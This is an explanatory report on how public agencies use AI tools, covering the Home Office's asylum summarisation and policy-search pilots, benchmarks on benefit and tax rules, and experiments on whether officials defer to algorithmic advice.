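Asylum Policy Search is a retrieval tool with a chat window. An official might ask how the authorities in a particular country treat religious converts. The tool searches the Home Office's country policy notes and past responses to requests for country information, then writes a summary with references. Officials are supposed to open the full document before relying on the answer. The Home Office limited the tool's functions to discourage officials from depending on it too much.

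Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, and the Home Office maintains that they cannot replace any part of the decision. But a summary could leave out a decisive fact, as Carol Brandt's did. In an asylum case, that might be a date that explains an apparent contradiction. The pilots needed to test whether officials still found such facts.

### The two pilots

The Home Office ran each pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Some officials in those units used the tool while others worked without it, and both groups logged their cases.

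| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Reported time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey answers from users | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
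| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving the Home Office puts at 32%. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy search, roughly 12 came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The two savings can't simply be added to make an hour per case, because the Home Office tested the tools separately and in different units.

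This is better evidence on casework than the Microsoft trials provide, because the officials were deciding real claims and were compared with colleagues doing the same job. In the policy search pilot, the two groups' cases also had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. But the Home Office does not say it assigned officials to the groups at random, and it warns that all its methods relied on self-reporting. Officials who know the pilot is about saving time may unintentionally report times that favour the tool.

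Officials who used the tools did not log more cases than those who did not, although a saving of 37 minutes a case might be expected to increase the number. In the summarisation pilot, each group logged about 3.2 cases per official per phase. In the policy search pilot, officials with the tool logged 5.4 cases each and those without it logged 7.1. This difference does not necessarily mean that the search tool slowed anyone down, because some officials may have logged their cases less faithfully than others or handled harder ones.

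Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group under the Home Office's usual procedure. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the faults they found in the summarisation pilot to the tool. The evaluation does not report how many decisions they reviewed or what proportions they upheld, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the check could have missed. The Home Office first writes that the results suggest the summarisation tool had no effect on quality, but its conclusion states this as fact, which a sample of unreported size cannot support.

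The evaluation also tested whether effects differed between groups of claimants. For the most common nationality, outcomes with and without the summaries did not differ significantly. Some groups were too small to test.

The only evidence on whether officials over-rely on the summaries comes from interviews, in which no official felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because officials who never saw a fact can't report how missing it affected their decision.

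### The summaries that officials never saw

Technical specialists read every summary before any official did. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and the cases they covered proceeded as usual. This protected the claimants in the pilot, but it also removed the best chance to learn whether officials notice a tool's mistakes.

Out of 1,000 unfiltered summaries, about 90 would be faulty at the pilot's rate. If officials caught nine faults in ten, nine bad summaries would go unnoticed, and if they caught half, 45 would. The pilot didn't test how many faults officials would catch, because they saw none of the summaries that the specialists had found faulty. The reassuring result on quality therefore applies to summaries that an expert had already checked, and doesn't show how decisions would turn out if officials received whatever the model produced.

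The 23-minute saving counts only the officials' time, and the evaluation does not include how long the specialists spent checking summaries. Checking a summary properly means comparing it with the transcript, and if that took a specialist more than 23 minutes, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. Removing the specialists would restore the saving, but the faulty summaries would then reach the people deciding the claims.

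In a different pilot, researchers could have measured directly what share of errors officials catch. They could have given officials summaries of closed cases, some with known errors and omissions, and counted how many the officials found when working at their normal pace. Because the cases were closed, nobody's claim would have been at risk.

In *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the Open Rights Group points out that the Home Office has not shown how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages and levels of complexity. The same number of failures would be a worse problem if concentrated among claimants who spoke through an interpreter, for example, than if scattered at random. The group also argues that the supplier regularly replaces versions of its models, which could change the output without the Home Office's knowledge. That is a good reason not to assume that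 an error rate from 2024 still applies, though it doesn't show that the summaries have become worse.

The pilot's evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the information in the summaries, a figure that needs even more care. It comes from the survey after the first phase, which 26 of the 60 officials answered, so the 23% is about six people. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office left their answers out. Even if the 26 had been a random sample of asylum officials, the true share could plausibly be between about 11% and 42%. The respondents were also rating only summaries that had passed the specialists' check.

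Both sides have since quoted the figure without giving the sample size. The Home Office repeated it to Parliament in April 2026 when an MP asked about error rates, and Alsherif and Deen cite it as 23% of caseworkers when they argue that human oversight is inadequate. The figure measures confidence rather than errors, and the sample is too small to show much about caseworkers in general. Doubt may also be useful, because an official who is not fully confident in a summary has a reason to open the transcript. The 77% who expressed no such doubt may include people who no longer open it.

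### Rollout and monitoring

The Home Office gave Asylum Policy Search to all its asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed in April 2026. It has told Parliament about them mostly through written answers by its minister Alex Norris. *Asylum* (2026), his answer dated 24 March, repeated the pilots' time savings and added that an assistant for writing asylum letters was in development, which would mean officials used the tools to write to claimants as well as to read their cases.

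The evaluation had recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and watching their accuracy closely in the early stages. When an MP asked on 10 April about accuracy and error rates, Norris gave the figures from the 2024 pilot, including the 9%. Another MP then asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that quality reviewers ask whether officials considered every document, and that the tool is only an aid. Norris did not mention any check on a summary before an official opens it.

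On the same day Norris gave an identical reply to a question about monitoring. For policy search, the department had continuing tests by subject experts and an inbox where officials could report errors. The inbox could collect only the errors that officials noticed. The department was still setting out the same approach to monitoring for the summaries, which had gone live the day before.

The rule that officials must read everything is the department's strongest safeguard, and it would largely deal with the problem if officials followed it. But it conflicts with the time saving, because an official who reads all 50 pages and then the summary has more to read than before. Some of the 23 minutes saved may come from the summary making the pages easier to take in, and some from officials reading the transcript less thoroughly. The pilot did not separate the two. Alsherif and Deen add that officials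 have no duty to verify a summary against its source. An official can read the transcript, as the minister's rule requires, and still not notice that the summary has changed a detail that later appears in the decision letter.

Claimants cannot do this checking for them. According to Alsherif and Deen, the department does not tell claimants it has used the tools, and they cannot see or correct the summary of their interview. Neither tool appeared in Britain's public register of government algorithms. The Home Office has also declined to release the prompt, the standing instruction for what the model should put in a summary. The prompt matters because it could, for instance, make the model list inconsistencies in the claimant's account without requiring it to include the explanations.

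Norris told Parliament on 13 April that the Home Office had assessed the tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots. A week later another minister, Tapp, wrote in *Asylum* (2026) that the department intended to publish updated equality assessments after the rollout but had not decided whether to publish the data protection ones. Critics object to more than the lack of disclosure, and the Open Rights Group has published a legal opinion that the tools are probably unlawful.

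In October 2026 the Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an account of a six-month investigation. It reported that samples taken after the rollout had a higher error rate than the pilot, and that experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also found no quality control on the text that the policy search tool writes. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed.

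That is a failure rate of 22%, more than double the pilot's 9%. If the 203 were a random sample, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. But the Home Office has not published its marking form or sampling results, so the checkers may have used a stricter standard than the specialists in 2024, or picked cases that looked difficult. The 203 and the 0.3% may also come from different checks, because together they would imply nearly 70,000 summaries in about three months. The figures come from opponents who want the Home Office to suspend the tools, but they are the only published figures on the summaries in live use, where no specialist removes the failures first.

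Britain's borders inspector may now look into the Home Office's asylum tools. The inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* article. The inspector would not confirm which topics it was considering. An earlier inspection found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be "varied". The Home Office told *WIRED* that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

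## Tests of the tools' accuracy on benefit, tax and immigration rules

The Home Office's failure rates for asylum summaries depend on a marking form that it has not published. Benchmark results are easier to compare because testers ask many models the same questions and mark every answer against the same criteria. No official takes part in these tests, so a score measures only the tool's output, not the decision that follows.

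A score can also cover very different tasks. In Carol Brandt's claim, a tool might have to state the rule on quitting for health reasons, apply that rule to her text message, or judge whether her account is credible. The law sets the rule, and how it applies is usually clear once the facts are complete. But two competent officials can disagree about credibility, so testers must first decide whose answer counts as correct.

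### Food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income American households buy food. States, or in some cases counties, run it under federal rules, so the right answer to a question often depends on where the claimant lives. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models answer claimants' questions about the programme. It has 459 questions covering all 50 states. Each question has about seven criteria for a good answer, which SNAP specialists validated. The published scores are based on a random sample of 230 questions.

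Each test involves three models. The model under test receives a question, for example whether a one-off bonus from work affects eligibility in Indiana. GPT-5.5 plays the claimant and gives details, such as the size of the bonus, if asked. Claude Opus 4.7 then marks the answers against the criteria.

On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. These scores show the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly, although Vals AI itself described an earlier score of 71.7% as how often a model gave correct answers. If a model had a 0.77 probability of meeting each of seven criteria independently, it would meet all seven only 16% of the time (0.77⁷). Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the real share of complete answers should be higher. Some criteria, such as warning against leaving a large balance on a benefit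 card, also matter less than others.

The marking is imperfect too. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the specialists on 100 of 124 criteria, and it more often failed an answer they had passed than the reverse, so the scores may be slightly low. That check used only answers from GPT-5.5, so it couldn't show whether a Claude model marks other Claude models' answers generously.

In June, Vals AI also compared how models scored when they could search the web, ask follow-up questions, do both or do neither. The average score was 28.2% with neither, 32.7% with search alone, 52.7% with follow-up questions alone and 58.4% with both. Asking questions is useful in casework, but the test may exaggerate the gain. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated claimant's instructions included points a good answer should cover, such as the notice period before the state removes unused benefits.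 The simulated claimant then asked about the notice, which a real claimant might not have known to do.

The sample conversation also shows why web search is a poor substitute for an agency's own documents. The model was asked how long benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules allow two methods, and the model could not find which one Missouri used because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. The model reported this and recommended planning for the stricter method, and its answer met three of the five criteria. A Missouri official can presumably read the memos, and so could a retrieval tool built for the department. Vals AI recommends building such tools but has not tested models with official documents supplied. Its scoring also gives no special credit for admitting a gap, though a confident wrong answer is far more dangerous to an official.

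Older tests show that an answer can be relevant but leave out a condition. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024 on SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Answers about a programme's overall eligibility criteria scored 90% for relevance but 40% for completeness. The two markers were not experts in the states' policies, and the models are now old. In related experiments, the researchers gave a model policy documents to turn into software rules. They concluded that this worked best when the policy logic was simple, and that people still had to review the output.

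Response time limits how far an agency can rely on the newer scores. Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time per question, which is too long for an official with a claimant on the telephone. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.29%.

### Tax and immigration

Tax answers are easier to mark because a return should have one correct final figure. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from staff at the tax-software firm Column Tax, gave models all the information needed for 51 simplified American returns. The best models calculated fewer than a third correctly.

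*TaxLab*, a more recent test from Columbia University's DAPLab, is closer to real work because some of the facts are missing at the start. The researchers wrote 3,142 rules, each linking a box on a tax form to an official source, and an accountant checked them. The researchers then used the rules to work out correct 2025 returns for 55 invented taxpayers. A model receives part of a taxpayer's information, a collection of IRS guidance and a blank return. It has to ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the questions asked, for the rest of the information.

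Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right on 64.0% of returns, the highest share among the nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got 91.9% of the checked fields right and reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns. If errors were independent, a model with 91.9% accuracy per field would get all ten fields right on a ten-field return only 43% of the time. An agency should therefore ask which measure a supplier is quoting.

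TaxLab also directly estimates the effect of supplying official documents. Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points. That is equivalent to four returns out of 55, so chance could account for some of the gain. DAPLab has not yet released the test, and its paper is still under review.

Another way to reduce errors is to have separate software do the calculation instead of the language model. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the model translates the statute and the taxpayer's facts into a formal logic program, which the software uses to compute the tax. The software applies the encoded rules consistently, but it cannot correct a translation error. If the model encodes a required condition as optional, the software will compute the wrong tax even though its arithmetic is correct.

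These American tests cover preparing a return, but tax officials more often check returns that others have prepared. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, includes tax inspection as well as recall and calculation. A good result on it would not transfer directly to a British or American tax office, which applies different law and procedure.

The food-assistance benchmark has only six questions on citizenship and immigration status, which Vals AI acknowledges is too few. Models in the June comparison averaged 51.7% on them. The questions concern eligibility for food assistance rather than the right to stay in a country, so the scores don't measure accuracy on asylum law. The Home Office's checks are more direct evidence about an asylum tool, but they cover interview summaries. Questions testing a tool's answers about a claimant's country would also need dates, because conditions there change.

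### Ranking people for housing

Homelessness services in St. Louis don't have enough intensive housing support for everyone who needs it. They use questionnaires to score households' vulnerability, but caseworkers can depart from the scores. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real questionnaire answers to test whether language models would rank people similarly.

The models compared two households at a time and chose which should get transitional housing. The researchers sampled about 40% of the possible pairs and combined the choices into a ranking. A household rose in the ranking by winning comparisons, especially against highly ranked households. The researchers ran the process twice for each model. Because the records were confidential, they used only two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek's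 7-billion-parameter chat model.

The table gives the correlation between each model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It also shows how well each ranking predicted who received intensive housing support, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Households | Llama, run against run | DeepSeek, run against run | Prediction from the main official score | Prediction from Llama | Prediction from DeepSeek |
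|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.54 |

The low agreement between runs is the most damaging result, because a household's place in the queue could depend on which run the agency used. That would be a problem whoever deserved housing. The models' rankings also had almost no correlation with the official scores, but this is harder to interpret. The instructions mentioned household need but left out the scoring rules, so the models had little chance of reproducing those scores. Critics have also accused the main official score of bias. Caseworkers' decisions are an uncertain standard too, since they depend partly on which homes are free.

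Pokharel and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but only on ten pairs of households whose data were already public. Each model usually made the same choice when asked about the same pair again, but the models disagreed with one another. Larger models might therefore produce steadier rankings on the full questionnaires, but the researchers did not test this, and all the models they used are now old. A steady ranking would still have to follow the priorities the community had chosen.

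### Finding the relevant case notes

In child welfare, even finding the relevant part of a file can require judgment. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. Each family has a service plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger or working with a mediator. The researchers again used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, asking it whether each case note showed progress on an activity. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and consulted colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones.

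The model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes in cases lasting up to 145 days and 72.7% in cases lasting 233 to 387 days. They would have agreed on about half if they had guessed at the same overall rates, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.60 in the short cases to 0.40 in the longer ones. The model wrongly marked 26.5% of irrelevant notes as relevant in the short cases and 47.0% in the longer ones. It missed between 13% and 15% of the relevant notes regardless of case length.

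Some of these errors have practical remedies. The researchers had removed names for privacy, so the model confused one parent's actions with the other's. It also missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it didn't connect a hospital's acronym with mental-health treatment. It summarised each note before judging relevance from the summary, so details missing from the summary could not affect the answer. A stronger model with a list of local terms might do better, but Moon and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 on this task.

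Other disagreements would remain. Under one plan, the agency was supposed to help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them instead. Agency colleagues could see reasons to count this as progress, but also reasons not to, because mediating was not the caseworker's job. In the longest cases, new problems made old plans obsolete. A tool that filtered the file by the existing plan could hide notes about the new problems, even if it applied the plan perfectly.

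### A simulation of checks on SNAP payments

An agency can avoid some of these difficulties by giving a tool a narrower job, such as checking wages against a payslip. From October 2027, an American state whose SNAP overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefit costs. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways to find errors before the money goes out.

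A statistical model can rank cases by risk so that experienced staff can search the riskiest ones for mistakes. A language model can instead automate a narrow task, reading each file and flagging specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wages a caseworker entered. If the two are combined, staff check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases that have no flags.

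The simulation used public records of errors from 2024, but no language model read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a model would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. Staff would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of those errors. An ordinary check would take ten minutes for each part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

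On those assumptions, the combined system brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the 6% threshold, compared with 25 for risk ranking and 19 for flags alone. Where the combined system and risk ranking both met the threshold, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much staff time. Flags alone did worse because a file contains no trace of a job the applicant never mentioned. This comparison excludes the cost of building and installing the tools.

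Much of the saving follows from the simulation's assumptions. A correction from a flag takes 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about eight minutes of staff time on average. An ordinary check takes 20 minutes per successful correction if every case has an error, and longer if some don't. One state reported that its experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, whereas the simulation allows 20 minutes for both. Halving the time for ordinary checks cut the cost ratio to 3.5, but that still allows twice the time the state reported. The simulation still showed a saving under all the alternatives that Chohlas-Wood tried, but the sevenfold figure is not a forecast.

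The simulation also assumes that a false flag wastes five minutes and does no other harm, but a real reviewer might believe it and cut a correct payment. The simulation doesn't show whether eligible people would be wrongly refused. In the combined system, staff don't search a flagged case for further errors, so they could miss a mistake about rent in a case flagged for a payslip. Chohlas-Wood recommends testing flags against human assessments of real files, then piloting them and also measuring delays and requests for documents.

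### Whose cases go wrong

An agency choosing a tool also needs to know whom its errors would affect. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. In real use, those mistakes would affect people with large medical bills. In the homelessness study, unanswered questions influenced some rankings, which could affect people who were reluctant to discuss drug use or self-harm. An overall score doesn't show either pattern, and invented cases can't show how errors vary by language or disability unless the testers include those differences.

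A tool's effect on decisions also depends on what share of its errors officials catch, which the asylum pilot did not test. If a tool makes errors in 10% of cases and officials catch 80% of them, 2% of cases end up wrong. A more accurate tool, with errors in 5% of cases, leaves 3% wrong if officials catch only 40% of them, perhaps because the errors look more plausible or because officials have come to trust the tool. A benchmark can estimate a tool's error rate on the cases it contains, but the share of errors officials catch depends on their workload and what other information they can see.

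## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice

An experiment can measure how often people catch a tool's errors, because the researcher controls both the advice and the evidence against it. Most of these experiments have used older or invented tools that give a score, a forecast or a recommendation, though a few recent trials have tested language-model assistants. Such advice usually supports a particular decision, so researchers can count how often people follow it. It is harder to measure whether people follow a summary that recommends nothing, like the one in Carol Brandt's case.

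### A low score and a good report

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, the participant saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

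One teacher scored 4 and the others scored 6 and 8, but the negative written assessment always went to one of the higher scorers. A participant who dismissed the lowest scorer was following the score against the written evidence. The first two studies used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from national and local government.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Followed it against a Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Followed it against a Dutch teacher |
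|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

Citizens followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice, and civil servants followed it less often. None of the studies found automation bias by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test. Few people deferred to the score at all, since about 80% of citizens dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Some of the 11% who followed the algorithm may have answered carelessly, since 7% to 9% of citizens dismissed the third teacher, whom neither the score nor the assessment ranked last.

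The studies are less informative about whether people judged the advice well, because there was no correct answer. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a good reason to follow the score, and some participants who ignored it may have given it too little weight.

### The teacher's name and the benefits scandal

In the second and third studies, half of the participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with a common Moroccan-Dutch surname, El Amrani, and the rest saw a typical Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc limited this comparison to participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants. Citizens followed the score more often when the lowest-scoring teacher was named El Amrani, a pattern of selective adherence.

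The study gives thin evidence that people follow advice selectively, and little direct evidence that they follow algorithms this way. The result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 two-sided). Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among them, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani and 6.2% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so treating them as one pattern is defensible.

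Civil servants, by contrast, followed the score less often when it counted against El Amrani. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relied on a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. A third of them gave the scandal as an example of the government using an algorithm.

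The contrast between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because the published odds ratios, 1.50 for citizens and 0.57 for civil servants, differ by about 2.9 standard errors. Professional training does not explain it well either, since training that removed prejudice should lead to equal treatment rather than a preference for El Amrani.

The scandal is a better explanation, and one comparison supports it. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had known, the gap must have been roughly five points. But this comparison concerns distrust of algorithms, not the teacher's name, and people who know about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

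The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, especially as the survey came from a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but consider a genuine reaction to the scandal more plausible. They can't tell the two apart, because they tested no civil servants before the scandal and no citizens after it. The civil servants were also older on average and saw only the sharpest version of the conflict, in which the lowest scorer had the best written assessment. The scandal probably affected the civil servants' answers, but that doesn't show that they would treat people equally in daily work or that the effect lasted.

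### Advice that fits professional judgment

Beliefs other than prejudices about a group can also affect how people take advice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers to help cut off suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, officers chose between two locations, one of which a mock AI system had recommended. The researchers had learned from interviews which location officers would normally prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, officers would normally choose the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

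Police officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched normal police judgment averaged about 5.3, while those that contradicted it averaged between 4.7 and 5.0, still above the midpoint. The difference was statistically significant but small. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation, though the data are also compatible with almost no increase.

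Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow advice that confirms what they already thought. Their evidence is stronger on whether officers trust advice than on whether they follow it, because the main results do not compare how often officers followed advice that matched their own judgement and advice that contradicted it. The researchers also dropped from the analysis a group that had received no recommendation, although a comparison with that group could have shown whether the advice changed anyone's choice. No location was known to be correct, so an officer who ignored contrary advice may have been correcting a mistaken recommendation or just keeping to a habit.

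If the conclusion holds for casework, officials would be most likely to miss the errors they already half believe.

Comparable experiments with tax or immigration officials are hard to find. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment agencies, a setting closer to welfare administration. Caseworkers received predictions of how long jobseekers would remain unemployed, which were meant to shift effort towards those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way intended. A tool can therefore change how officials treat people without having the effect its designers wanted. This is especially likely with a forecast, because caseworkers must decide for themselves how to act on it.

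### Why the results differ

In the Dutch school-board task, the evidence against the score was in the same table as the score, so nobody had to look for it. Brandt's official would have to open the file and read as far as answer nine. This extra effort appears to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. The Dutch studies also tested only errors of commission, so they could not detect errors of omission, which a summary like Brandt's is likely to cause.

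Experience with a tool may also affect how much officials defer to it. Much of the earlier evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use reliable automation. The school-board participants encountered their scoring system once and had only the researchers' assurance that it was accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential as they use accurate tools repeatedly.

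Expertise and stakes are difficult to separate, because studies of experts often use tasks the experts care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on unfamiliar tasks, and three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence. (These add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted one study twice.) All four studies without such evidence tested experts on suitable tasks.

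The survey suggests that online workers have little incentive to check recommendations carefully, since they earn more by finishing quickly. That is a good reason to discount some of the laboratory evidence. But an official with a long queue also gains by finishing quickly, and so may not check carefully either, even though the claimant has much more at stake than anyone in an online survey.

If people see the advice immediately, as the police officers did, researchers can't know what each person would otherwise have chosen. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other, in line with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38.

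The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The rate should be higher among cases in which a correct expert received wrong advice, because the 560 also include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already mistaken. Time pressure did not change the overall rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

People may also change their answers simply because they get a second look. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, includes a control condition that can help separate this effect from the influence of advice. Participants identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, receive a recommendation from a person or an algorithm, and can then revise their answer. The recommendation is randomly right or wrong, and participants in the control condition receive none.

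### Explanations, warnings and judging first

Half of the conditions in the police study included a reason for the recommendation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. These explanations did not significantly affect trust. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, but anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40 would fit the data. The officers probably already knew how robbers escape, so they may have learned little from the explanation.

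Greater trust would be a poor result if the advice were wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even incorrect ones. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that fairness explanations made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. However, it measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which also rises when they accept correct advice.

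A reference to the source may be more useful to an official than an explanation of the AI model's reasoning, though it wouldn't show what the assistant had left out. The summaries in the Home Office's pilot lacked such references.

Green cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system. The Home Office's rule that officials must read all the evidence is a similar instruction. It may help some officials, but the department would need to test whether it makes them catch more errors.

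Civil servants who took part in the experiment after the Dutch benefits scandal followed the algorithm's score about half as often as the identical score from consultants. The scandal was a far stronger warning than most training courses can provide, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of a warning, and it doesn't show that the civil servants had become better at recognising bad advice.

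There is better support for asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. Green cites two experiments in which this could improve the joint result. Automation bias persisted in the tumour-cell study even though all the experts had judged first. But the study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it doesn't show how much judging first helped.

Having officials judge a case before they see the tool's output suits some tools better than others. An official can easily decide whether a tax return looks wrong before seeing its risk score. Judging a case before seeing its summary would mean reading the whole file, which removes most of the time saving. Agencies could require officials to judge first in a random sample of cases and compare the results, though this would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

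### Green's argument and a trial in child protection

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches rely on abilities people have not shown.

A restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to satisfy, because an agency can add a person who approves whatever the system produces. Letting people override the system goes further, but it helps only if they can tell when to do so. Green cites experiments in which people rejected accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. In London, police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often erred the other way, overriding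 recommendations to release defendants before trial. Some were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

A requirement for meaningful human input usually means that the person must be able to disagree with the tool, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have the power to disagree and often use it badly, that explanations do not reliably improve decisions, and that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. This is a serious problem for any definition of meaningful human involvement in terms of authority, information and time, because an official could have all three and still defer to the tool.

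Green also thinks that promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt a faulty tool and then blame the official when the tool causes harm. He says an agency that expects officials to override a tool often should improve the tool or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. They could use the tool only after public review and approval.

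Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about crime, and some comes from laypeople with no experience of the task. People's frequent mistakes also don't show that they add nothing. That depends on whether people with the tool do better than both people without it and the tool alone.

The best evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with child-protection workers in a Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The workers met in teams of about five to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of placement in foster care within two years. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

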